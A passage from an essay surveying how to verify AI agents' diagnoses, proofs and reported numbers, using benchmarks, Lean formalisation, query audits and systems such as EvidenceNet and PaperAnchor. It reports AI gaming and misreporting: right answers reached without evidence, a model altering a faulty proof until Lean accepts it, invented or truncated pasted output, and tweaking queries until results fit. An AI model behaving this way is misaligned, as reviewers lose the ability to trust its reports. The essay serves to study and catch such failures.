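4. **Replay.** The agent gets a description of the symptom and chooses its own queries, which the snapshot answers.

Of 800 planned faults, 46 never produced a stable symptom that an agent could diagnose. The other 754 make up the benchmark and cover 57 types of fault.

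The required observations form an evidence graph. One OnlineBoutique case concerns the currency service. Kubernetes forwards a service's requests to programs that carry certain labels, and here the forwarding rule demanded two labels, `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`. The running program lacked the second label, so the requests had nowhere to go. The graph for this case contains four observations, called milestones:

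- M1: the service has no programs behind it.
- M2: the forwarding rule demands both labels.
- M3: the running program lacks `env=production`.
- M4: a configuration file shows the rule and the program's labels together.

The evidence is closed when this formula is true:

M1 ∧ [M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)]

The agent must see the symptom and then either read the configuration file or look up both sides of the mismatch. M1 must come before the configuration checks, but M2 and M3 can come in either order. Any query that reveals the required fact counts, so an agent can establish M3 by listing programs with their labels, describing one program, or reading the description from which Kubernetes starts it. Extra queries don't count against closure. Two people with experience running such systems reviewed every graph, and a third settled their disagreements, which led to revisions of 9.4% of the graphs.

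The benchmark scores the answer and the investigation separately. An answer is correct only if it names both the faulty component and the type of fault. Milestone coverage gives partial credit for the investigation. It averages the scores of parts joined by "and" and takes the highest score among parts joined by "or". An agent that establishes M1 and M2 and then stops gets (1 + ½) / 2 = 0.75. Its evidence closure is 0 because it never compared the rule with the program. Another score credits a milestone only if the agent had established its prerequisites by then.

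### Right answers without the evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* compared eleven models, allowing each up to 20 steps per case. GLM-5.1 had the highest accuracy on OnlineBoutique, at 0.78 against an average of 0.59, and GPT-5 had the highest on TrainTicket, at 0.68 against an average of 0.49. On TrainTicket's hardest faults, such as network delays that leave every service looking healthy, GPT-5 solved none and the best model solved 29%.

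Accuracy and closure came apart in both directions, as three of the models show on OnlineBoutique:

| Model | Correct diagnosis | Evidence closed | Correct but not closed | Closed but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% |

About half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked part of the evidence. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 was right without full evidence in 29.4% of cases. Qwen3-14B, by contrast, often retrieved all the evidence it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion. This is possible because closure records what the tools returned, not how the model interpreted it.

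A run might score as incomplete only because the graph left out a valid route to the answer. To check, the researchers read 100 runs in which an agent was right without closure. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without looking for the fault behind it. In 22, it had guessed among several causes that still fitted its observations. In the remaining five, it had established the cause by a valid route missing from the graph. An agent also gets no credit for ruling out every alternative without looking at the fault itself. Some engineers would be less strict, but the rule makes sense if somebody is about to change the faulty part.

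The missing step was often small. In one case, the agent found that the shipping service had no programs behind it and that its forwarding rule looked for `shipping_service`. It correctly reported a mismatch but never looked at the program's actual label, `shippingservice`. In another, the typical slow response of a product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to about 4 seconds, and the agent blamed a deliberate delay in the code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had not opened any source files, so its report gave engineers no line of code to check.

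Whether a model closes the evidence depends partly on the program that runs it. With GLM-5.1 and a limit of 50 tool calls, a simple loop closed the evidence in 38% of TrainTicket cases, while the coding tool Codex closed it in 81%. Accuracy rose less, from 55% to 67%, and the model processed about 1.6 times as much text with Codex. A longer investigation does not guarantee that the evidence is closed. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, took almost 16 steps per OnlineBoutique case but closed the evidence in 19% of them, partly because nearly half of its queries repeated earlier ones.

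Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, found the same pattern in databases, where a fault may raise no error. In their running example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table of exchange rates is supplying the previous day's rates. The error passes through the payments and revenue tables to the dashboard. Two agents both name the exchange-rate table as the cause. The first has inspected the rates and the payments and followed the connections between the tables. The second has read little more than the dashboard figure and a log, and covered only a third of the evidence path. Kwok and colleagues call the second agent's answer a lucky guess, which they define as a correct answer from an agent that inspected less than half of the accepted path.

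On average, seven commercial models found the right cause in 48% of cases, and 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses. That 18% is well below GPT-5's rate of incomplete evidence, but Kwok and colleagues require only half the path, while the Kubernetes benchmark requires all of it. They also accept only one path per case, so a correct answer based on good evidence elsewhere can be counted as a lucky guess. After they used the measure to choose training examples, the share of correct answers with enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%, and accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%.

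### How agents misread what they find

Lu and colleagues sort the recurring causes of wrong diagnoses into evidence the agent left out, evidence it misinterpreted, and reasoning with no evidence behind it. In one of their examples, the agent reaches the faulty service but never opens its measurements, then goes back to the service with the symptom and blames that one. They wrote additional instructions and checks to counter these three errors, which raised the share of incidents the agent diagnosed correctly by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model, the agent design and the benchmark.

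Agents also overlook the significance of missing data. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, some treated a service's missing logs as a lack of evidence, when the logs were missing because the service had failed. Others created misleading evidence. An agent that tests a connection on the wrong port gets a real connection failure, which it can report as a symptom of the incident. A reviewer who reruns the test will get the same failure.

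Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate cases where an agent lacked evidence from cases where it misread the evidence it had. They gave a second agent the correct answer and asked it to build a chain of evidence from the data to that answer. If the second agent succeeded, they classed the first agent's failure as a gap in reasoning. This method probably overcounts reasoning gaps, as they acknowledge, because anyone who knows the answer can find a chain that would not have stood out beforehand. Reviewers face a milder form of the same problem, because once a report has named version 12, the log lines it quotes all seem to point to that version.

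They then turned these audits into written rules for telling faults apart, using incidents from one installation of a system, and tested the rules on another installation. With the same extracted evidence, the share of fully correct answers rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. It reached only 19.2% with rules that a model wrote from just the names of the faults and measurements. The agent had lacked knowledge of how each fault shows up in that system, which an experienced engineer on the team can often supply.

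Some errors in a transcript can indicate that the answer is wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) ran six open models on 48,000 simulated failure scenarios and labelled 16 kinds of reasoning failure, with a language model doing most of the labelling. Some of these reasoning failures predicted whether the final answer was correct. A reviewer can use these signs only by reading the reasoning, which an agent's short report usually leaves out.

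### Keeping rival explanations in the report

An agent can make the reviewer's job easier by reporting which explanations it rejected and why. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this idea. The system keeps several hypotheses at once and breaks each into claims that evidence could test. Specialised agents mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. Each hypothesis's score is its supporting assessments minus its contradicting ones.

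In the shop, the hypothesis that version 12 is at fault might include two claims. The evidence supports "the failures began after the release" but contradicts "version 11 is unaffected", so the score is 0. The hypothesis that the bank is down predicts that both versions fail equally and that the bank's status page reports an outage. Both predictions hold, so the score is 2. Bi and colleagues use the score only to rank hypotheses, not as a probability. A single solid contradiction can rule out a hypothesis that has plenty of support, so the system also lists unresolved conflicts and does not call a case resolved while an important one remains. It can end a case as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence.

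On 66 real incidents, hypothesis tracking raised the system's final-answer score from 51.0 to 57.7 and its investigation score from 44.0 to 50.5. With tracking, the system completed 62 cases instead of 65, took about 45% longer and used about 40% more text. These are modest gains on a judge's scale, and they don't show whether the unfinished cases were the ones the system would have got wrong. But an engineer who reads "stalled between the release and the bank" knows what to check next, which she would not know from a confident wrong answer.

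### Diagnostic accuracy in late 2026

Published accuracy varies widely because benchmarks have different requirements. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, is one of the stricter tests and covers 59 Kubernetes incidents. An agent that misses any true root cause scores zero for that attempt, and one that finds them all loses credit for each extra cause it lists. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. Longer investigations did not help. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored 30%, and models that investigated for too long tended to list side effects as causes.

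| Benchmark | What the agent must name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenRCA* | Every requested detail: component, reason, start time | 34–47% across its systems, the best published scores that Gopal and Krishnan cite |
| Artificial Analysis and IBM | All root causes and nothing else | 47%, best model |
| Kwok and colleagues | The faulty database object | 48%, average of seven models |
| *Cloud-OpsBench* | Component and type of fault | 78% and 68%, best models on the two applications |

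These figures probably understate what the best agents can do now, because newer models are already in use. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, were among the strongest models in the Kubernetes comparison and are several generations old. An average can also hide where a method works. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) point out in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a method's lead on a combined score doesn't show which of the tested systems it leads on. An engineer would learn more from how an agent did on her own company's past incidents. Based on the published figures, she should expect a substantial share of its diagnoses to be wrong.

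### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

Repairing the suspected fault tests the diagnosis. If version 12 fails because it stores data without a limit, then adding a limit should stop the failures. C and Yashwanth use this idea in TraceRoot, a benchmark they present in *Executable Ground Truth*. The agent reads logs and edits the faulty source file. An end-to-end reproducer, a program that replays the failing scenario through the whole system, then tests whether the failure is gone, so no person or language model has to judge the agent's explanation.

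Three models with a reasoning mode fixed all five incidents. Three models without a reasoning mode fixed only one each, mostly because they never finished. That failure would not show up in a test that grades only written reports. But five incidents is a very small sample. An agent that fixes only 55% of such incidents would still fix all five about 5% of the time.

A passing reproducer shows that the symptom is gone under the conditions it replays, but the cause may remain. In the shop, an agent could double the servers' memory, restart them every hour, or make the checkout wait longer before timing out. With any of these changes, payments would go through in a ten-minute test while version 12 kept storing data without a limit. The engineer can catch this by checking memory use, which comes earlier in the causal chain. If the diagnosis is right and the repair addresses it, memory readings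 should stay flat under steady traffic. If they still climb, the repair has only delayed the failure.

She should also run the reproducer before the repair, to confirm that it fails, and again after undoing the repair. If the failure doesn't return, something else may have fixed it, such as the restart or the bank coming back online.

### Is a right answer enough in an emergency?

An engineer at a shop whose payments are failing might reasonably say she doesn't care how the agent reached its answer. If version 12 is at fault, going back to version 11 fixes the problem whether the agent guessed or investigated thoroughly, and every minute spent collecting evidence costs the shop money.

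She learns whether the guess was lucky only after she has acted on it. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5's diagnosis was right about 90% of the time when its evidence was complete and about 54% of the time when it was incomplete. On TrainTicket, the figures were about 96% and 49%. She has no ready-made evidence graph for a new incident, so she can't look up whether a report's evidence is complete, but she can ask whether the agent compared versions, traced the path, and looked at the faulty part itself.

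How much evidence she needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose acting on a correct diagnosis saves *S* minutes of outage and acting on a wrong one wastes *C* minutes. Acting is better than waiting when *pS* > (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that the diagnosis is right. At 54%, she should act if *C* is less than about 1.2 times *S*. At 90%, *C* can be up to nine times *S*. Returning to version 11 takes a few minutes and is easy to undo, so an unproven diagnosis can justify it. But she should insist on the missing evidence before switching to a backup database that may lack the last hour's orders.

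So the objection holds for quick, reversible repairs, but it is no reason for her to close the incident once payments recover. A rollback can also destroy evidence, because restarting the servers wipes the memory that would have shown what version 12 was storing. She can still finish the diagnosis after the shop is working again if she saves a snapshot before the rollback, or takes one server out of service and leaves it on version 12.

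## Whether the check tests what the agent claimed

With the shop working again and a snapshot saved, the engineer can run as many queries as she likes, but a query helps her only if it tests what the agent claimed. This match between query and claim is called fidelity.

Eigner and colleagues describe two gaps between a claim and the verdict a reviewer sees. The first arises when somebody turns the claim into a check (a query, program or formula) that means something slightly different. The second arises when a tool runs the check incorrectly. A sound tool, such as a well-tested database, closes only the second gap, because it receives the query and not the original claim.

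How closely a check must match the claim depends on what the reviewer wants to know. A check has statement fidelity if it covers the same objects, conditions, quantities and conclusion as the claim, and if everything the claim mentions exists. It has argument fidelity if it also follows the author's reasoning. Statement fidelity is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether payments failed more often on version 12, but a mathematician who wants to know whether her own proof is right needs both.

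### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Mathematics has the most reliable tools, so it is the clearest example of what such tools can't check. In Lean, a proof-checking program, an author writes both a statement and its proof as code. A small core program checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. An author can mark an unfinished step with the placeholder `sorry`, and a reader can list the axioms a proof depends on with one command. If there are no placeholders and no extra axioms, the formal statement is proved, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the English sentence it is meant to express.

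*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "There are infinitely many prime numbers" are both true. If an AI translates the sentence about odd numbers into Lean but writes "prime" by mistake, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Default values are harder to spot. Lean's mathematical library gives some functions a value where mathematicians would call them undefined. For example, it defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. Bastounis and colleagues define *n* as the smallest natural number for which *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. They set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and state that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. No such *n* exists, because *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution, so *r* doesn't exist either. But in Lean, *n* becomes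 0 and *r* becomes 1, and Lean accepts the proof without a warning.

In one of the best-known AI results of 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean version, which differ in at least two steps. One step of the written proof bounds *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding step in Lean needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker bound. At another step, the Lean version proves a different inequality by a different method.

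Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean version can't be used to confirm the written argument, which is the part that mathematicians will read and learn from. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the theorem still holds.

They also show how a wrong argument can pass. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who saw only Lean's verdict would have thought the original proof was correct.

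Bastounis and colleagues blame the usual working method, in which an AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it. Any accepted proof ends the process, so a change to the argument counts as progress if it removes an error message. An agent that keeps editing a database query until the numbers fit its explanation has the same problem.

Authors can help by stating where the formal version differs from the written one, because a reviewer can judge a few listed differences much faster than she can find them. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) does this for its Lean version. For instance, one Lean definition allows dimension zero and excludes even degrees outright, while the written paper excludes even degrees by an argument that the Lean code does not cover. The paper also states that the code has no unfinished steps and uses only Lean's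 three standard axioms.

### Can a program settle fidelity?

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every question of fidelity. Their proof uses a family of definitions like the one with *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n*. Each definition takes a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, in *n* and at least nine other variables, and names the smallest *n* for which the polynomial has no root in natural numbers. Such an *n* exists only for some polynomials. A faithful translator has to determine whether it exists, because it should refuse to translate a definition of a number that doesn't exist.

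To confirm that a single *n* qualifies, the translator must rule out infinitely many possible roots. This is as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. The translator must also search infinitely many values of *n*, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would fail on some of these definitions. Bastounis and colleagues make the problem harder without limit by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists".

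The theorem has little bearing on ordinary cases. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every polynomial, but a program could still settle nearly all the definitions that people write. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "undecided", which Eigner and colleagues accept as a legitimate result. A translator that required proof that the number exists before proceeding would avoid errors from the default value, although it would reject some sound definitions. A query on a saved log searches a finite table, so the engineer can always find out whether a matching line exists.

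The best reason to keep a human in the process may be that many claims are ambiguous, and only the person who made a claim knows what she meant. Eigner and colleagues treat the theorem as a reason, but that seems to me the wrong one, since people can't solve the halting problem either.

### How often translations change the meaning

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often Lean accepts a statement that doesn't mean what its source means. They had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The agent could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) also passed a test for meaning, in which two language models each had to score the translation at least 9 out of 10.

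Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the models had rejected. The majority found a real mismatch in 54 and judged the other 13 faithful, so at least 27% of the translations that Lean accepted had the wrong meaning. An expert confirmed 67 of 70 translations that the models had passed. Lean accepted more translations when the agent had its tools, mostly because of Lean's error messages, but nearly half of the additional translations failed the test for meaning.

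Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, passed 83% of the translations by each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. Two models further reviewed the newer models' 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors. One of the reviewers was Claude Opus 5.5, so it was partly judging its own translations.

Longer texts remain difficult. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking that the translations kept the original meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of that book's target statements had Lean versions, but the user could not find a version without a fatal error.

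These findings matter for OpenAI's 719 mathematics manuscripts, where about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, and OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which uses the launch count of 722 manuscripts. According to the repository, the results without Lean versions may have problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises more Lean versions as they become available.

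The written Navier–Stokes proof runs to more than 120 pages, but because it has a Lean version, a reviewer who wants to know only whether the theorem is true can read just the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Without it, she would have to check the whole argument.

### Testing one query from the shop

Eigner and colleagues propose several ways to prevent or catch mismatches between a claim and its check. The reviewer freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. If several tools check a claim, each check starts from the frozen wording, because a check copied from another tool's code would repeat its misreadings. Someone then translates each check's code literally into a plain sentence and compares it with the claim. Finally, someone changes one condition at a time and reruns the check. If the claim depends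 on that condition but the verdict stays the same, the check was not using it.

Suppose the shop's agent claims that payments failed more often on version 12 than on version 11 between 14:00 and 14:30, and attaches this query:

```sql
SELECT
    version,
    countIf(status = 'failed') / count() AS failure_rate
FROM payment_snapshot
WHERE timestamp >= toDateTime('2026-01-14 14:00:00', 'UTC')
  AND timestamp <  toDateTime('2026-01-14 14:30:00', 'UTC')
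GROUP BY version
```

The query returns 30.8% for version 12 and 18.2% for version 11, which seems to confirm the claim. Read back literally, it calculates "for each version, the share of lines in the payment log with the status 'failed'". But the claim is about payments, and the shop writes a new line for every attempt. When the bank doesn't respond, version 11 tries twice before it gives up, while version 12 tries four times. If all the other orders go through at the first attempt, the snapshot contains:

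| | Version 11 | Version 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Orders never paid | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Attempts | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| Failed attempts | 200 (18.2%) | 400 (30.8%) |

Customers were equally likely to fail to pay on either version. The engineer can confirm this by keeping only the last attempt for each order and rerunning the query, which then returns 10% for both. The original verdict depended on repeated attempts, which aren't part of the claim.

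She can also move the time window to the day before the release, when no server ran version 12. The query should then return no row for version 12. If it returns one, the `version` column must record something else, such as the version of the customer's app.

Eigner and colleagues reserve four decisions for a human:

1. **Before the run**, the human states the claims, what would count as success, and any reading that the agent must not choose for itself. The engineer could specify that a payment has failed if the order is still unpaid at 14:30.
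2. **After the checks have run**, she reviews how the agent interpreted the claims. If she had not defined a failed payment, the agent should have tested attempts and orders as two separate claims, and she would now see that they got opposite verdicts.
3. **After an audit of the checks against the claims**, she decides what to do about each mismatch. She can ask for a better check, accept the mismatch with a label, openly amend the claim, or stop and record that the claim remains unproven.
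4. **At the end**, she accepts or rejects the results and decides what the report should say. Here she would delete the claim about payments but keep the finding that version 12 makes more attempts, since the extra traffic could slow the shop down.

Eigner and colleagues tried the early stages on two short mathematical claims. One stated that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The agent split it into two claims, one for each reading, before running any tool. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the value 1/e but couldn't prove that it was the maximum.

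The trial shows that the procedure can expose an ambiguity, but two claims are too few to show how often it would catch a misreading in practice. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on either claim. In their implementation, the same AI writes the checks for every tool, reads them back and carries out the audit, so a single misunderstanding could go undetected through all three stages.

Asking questions can also reveal mismatches between a program and a written description of what it does. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, take a question and its answer from the code, then have a language model answer the same question from the description alone. For example, if the code gives a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000 but the answer from the description is 20%, one of the description's thresholds is wrong.

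For 15 programs from a public credit-card application, the answers agreed on 58.7% of 911 test questions. After seven rounds of corrections guided by other questions, they agreed on 88.5%. The score depends heavily on how the questions are worded. For 90 facts about the code, agreement was 22.2% when the questions came from a fixed template and 44.4% when a language model phrased them. The individual disagreements are therefore more useful than the overall score. In the shop, it would have been enough to ask whether an order that fails once and then goes through counts as a failed payment.

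### When a crash does not show a vulnerability

Security reports often include a demonstration, a short program supposed to show the flaw. Suppose an agent reports that anyone who uploads a product photo can take over a shop's image server. The agent's demonstration passes an image width of −1 directly to the function that decodes photos, and the function crashes. The software's maintainer runs the demonstration and gets the same crash every time.

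The crash is real, but the claim was about an attacker who uploads a photo. The upload page might reject any file with a negative width, in which case no attacker can reach the faulty function that way. Even if a photo got through, the crash might only stop the server for a moment, which is much less serious than a takeover.

A faithful demonstration would start with only the access an attacker would have. It would upload a photo through the ordinary page of a test copy of the shop, then do something that requires control of the server, such as reading a private file. As with version 12, the maintainer could then test the diagnosis by repairing the function and repeating the upload. A maintainer who receives many such reports can first check what access each demonstration starts with.

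### Bugs with no general oracle

A crash is easy to detect. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as using memory safely, from rules specific to one program, such as allowing each voter only one vote. A tool can look for memory errors in any program without knowing what the program is for, but it can't check the voting rule that way, because a program that counts a vote twice may run without crashing.

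Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, where a program breaks one of the implicit rules, or invariants, that govern how it should work. Testers have to work out the rule before they can test for the bug.

Sometimes a second program can serve as the oracle. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) recommends writing a fast version of an algorithm and a slow, simple one, then comparing their answers on many random inputs. He built a random tester for a Rust text-search library. An old version of the library returned "b" instead of "zabb" when it searched "zabb" for either "b" or any character followed by "abb". The tester found this bug and another one. However, matklad admits he already knew which bug he was looking for, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method finds unknown bugs.

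An agent can also try to infer the rules itself. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent propose properties that code should have and test them on generated inputs. The agent found bugs in widely used packages such as NumPy and Pandas. The researchers still validated the bugs extensively by hand, because a test can also fail when the agent has inferred the wrong rule.

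*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results of Anthropic's December 2026 comparison of four methods on 21 known logic bugs from four open-source projects. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if an input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. The model had to infer the broken rule from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials.

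| Method | Found blind | Found with the rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proofs that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (tracing code with symbols instead of values), driven by a model | 0 | 2 confirmed, of 13 found by reading the code |

The two methods based on reasoning about the code found nearly all the bugs when given the rule, but missed about half of them or more without it. Newer models are getting better at working out the rules for themselves. In blind code review, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

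The scoring is also an imperfect test of understanding. The researchers assumed that a model whose input triggered a bug had correctly understood the broken rule, but a model with 1,000 tries could trigger a bug by accident. Such accidents were probably rare, since fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials.

A bigger limitation is that the oracle only works for bugs somebody has already repaired. Anthropic also found previously unknown bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and other software. A new bug has no repaired version to compare with, so a reviewer has to decide whether the program broke a rule or the agent misunderstood what the program was meant to do.

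### Claims with no runnable check

For some claims, nobody can write a check. If an agent reports that one research proposal is more promising than another, no query or proof will show whether it is right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would average 50%, and with 92 pairs, a guesser would score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 tests.

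Models have improved in other areas but not on this test. When Sarah Wang reran it in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A reviewer who asks a second model whether the first one chose well therefore learns very little. Asking an expert is better, but if people match the experts' labels only about 77% of the time, a single expert's disagreement doesn't show that the agent was wrong.

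A reviewer can still check parts of such a claim. If the agent prefers a proposal because nobody has tried it and it needs only one machine, she can search the literature and run a small trial. The proposal could pass both tests and still be a poor idea. The shop's agent might also recommend adding a second bank. A reviewer can run queries to find out how long the first bank was down and how many orders the shop lost, but the owners have to decide whether a second contract is worth the money.

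## Who writes the check, who runs it and when

The shop's agent wrote the query about failed payments, ran it, and reported the result. If the agent misunderstood what counts as a failed payment, it probably made the same mistake in the query and in the claim the query was meant to test, so the two agree and both are wrong. How much evidence a check adds beyond the agent's own report depends on who wrote the check, who ran it, and whether the agent could have changed the data.

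| Who wrote the query | Who ran it | Could the agent change the logs? | What could still mislead the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Yes | Invented or shortened output, altered logs, a query that tests something else |
| Agent | Engineer | Yes | Altered logs, a query that tests something else |
| Agent | Engineer | No | A query that tests something else |
| Engineer | Engineer | No | Her own mistakes, or logs that were wrong from the start |

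An agent can change the logs without being dishonest, for example by restarting a service that overwrites its own log or by deleting lines it takes for duplicates. Read-only access prevents this. A snapshot taken before the agent starts also gives the engineer an unaltered copy, but one taken afterwards includes any changes the agent made. The shop's agent could only read the logs, so the engineer can rely on the copy she saved later.

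### Pasted output and fresh runs

A report may include what looks like database output, with column names and row counts, but the model wrote that text too. It may have copied the output exactly, left out some rows, or filled in plausible values, and the reader can't tell which. An engineer who runs the query sees the actual output, even if the query is a bad one.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system for computer networks with this separation built in. Each agent configures one router, a device that passes traffic between networks. A router can accept a change that has no useful effect on the rest of the network, so an agent's report that its command succeeded doesn't show whether the job is done. After the change, a program called the broker queries the relevant routers and stores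 the full output with the router's identity, the command and the time. Agents can read these records but can't create or edit them. The broker also counts configuration changes and treats any record from before the latest change as out of date.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of fresh observations by replaying 45 recorded sequences of agents' commands on new copies of a network. The network ended up as intended in all but 13 cases. A method that saw only the commands and their immediate results approved none of the 45, so it let no failures through but also missed all 32 successes. EvidenceNet, which queried the routers afterwards, made the right decision in all 45.

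In one test, researchers prepared 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record, or predated a fault. A checker that read only the content accepted all of them, while simple rules that compared each record's source and time with the requirements rejected every set.

The broker protects against the agents, but if a router reports a false state, the broker will record it. A digital signature wouldn't help, because it shows who issued a record and whether anyone changed it later, but not whether it was true. The shop's engineer likewise depends on her logs being accurate.

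### A recipe for every number

*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) applies the same idea to numbers in text. In a common workflow, a coding agent writes a research paper from a folder of results, then revises it several times in response to an AI reviewer. During a revision, an accuracy of 81.8% in the data can accidentally become 84.8% in the text.

With PaperAnchor, the agent must attach a recipe to every number it adds or changes. A recipe is a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data, with a one-line description in plain English. After each edit, a program reruns the recipes and compares the results with the text without using a language model. This took less than a second on five of eight test papers and about 80 seconds on the slowest.

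If the shop's agent had to do this for its incident report, the recipe for "18.2% of payments on version 11 failed" might look like this:

```python
@source("fail_v11", means="failed payments on version 11, in percent")
def fail_v11():
    rows = load("logs/payments.json")
    v11 = [r for r in rows if r["version"] == 11]
    failed = [r for r in v11 if r["status"] == "failed"]
    return 100 * len(failed) / len(v11)
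```

A number passes if its recipe meets three rules:

1. The recipe's value rounds to the printed number at the printed precision.
2. The recipe reads at least one file of raw data from outside the paper's own folder. Every file it reads must be in a snapshot taken at the start of the session and must not have changed since. Written notes don't count as data, because they go out of date.
3. The recipe doesn't contain the printed number and doesn't do any rounding itself.

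As a formula, the check is:

pass ⇔ |*r* − *v*| ≤ ½ × 10^(−*d*) ∧ *F* ≠ ∅ ∧ *F* ⊆ *D* ∧ ¬*banned*

Here *r* is the recipe's value, *v* is the printed number, and *d* is the number of decimal places in *v*. *F* is the set of files the recipe opened, *D* is the set of unchanged data files in the snapshot, and *banned* is true if the recipe breaks the third rule.

In the paper's example, the text gives 84.8 and the recipe returns 81.8421. The tolerance for a number with one decimal place is 0.05, and the difference is 2.9579, so the number fails. The program shows the agent the recipe's value and prompts it to confirm that the recipe calculates the quantity described in the sentence. If the recipe does, the agent should change the text, not the recipe. The corrected number, 81.8, differs from the recipe's value by 0.0421 and passes.

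In PaperAnchor, the run is independent and the data are protected, but the agent still writes the check. Nguyen and Bagci chose this because a program that isn't told which calculation the agent used has to search the results for a matching value, and a large folder contains a match for almost any number. They altered every decimal number in papers from ten code repositories and searched for both the real and the altered values. The search found a plausible source for 94.8% of the real numbers and 91.2% of the altered ones.

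PaperAnchor can't tell when a recipe calculates the wrong quantity. The shop's recipe returns 18.1818, so "18.2% of payments on version 11 failed" passes, even though the log counts attempts, not orders. The program checks only the arithmetic, so whoever compares the recipe with the sentence must judge whether the recipe calculates what the sentence describes.

### Automatic and optional checks

Nguyen and Bagci also tested when the check should run. They took 24 draft papers and planted 138 errors in them. Of these, 96 made the paper's own method look 6 to 13% better, and the rest changed only a last digit. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to a review. They repeated this with the same papers and errors under seven arrangements:

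| Arrangement | Errors corrected, of 138 | Errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 61 | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Agent may run the check if it wants to | 67 | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Placebo that refuses some edits at random | 73 | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by a larger model at the end | 135 | 0.12 | 14.0 |
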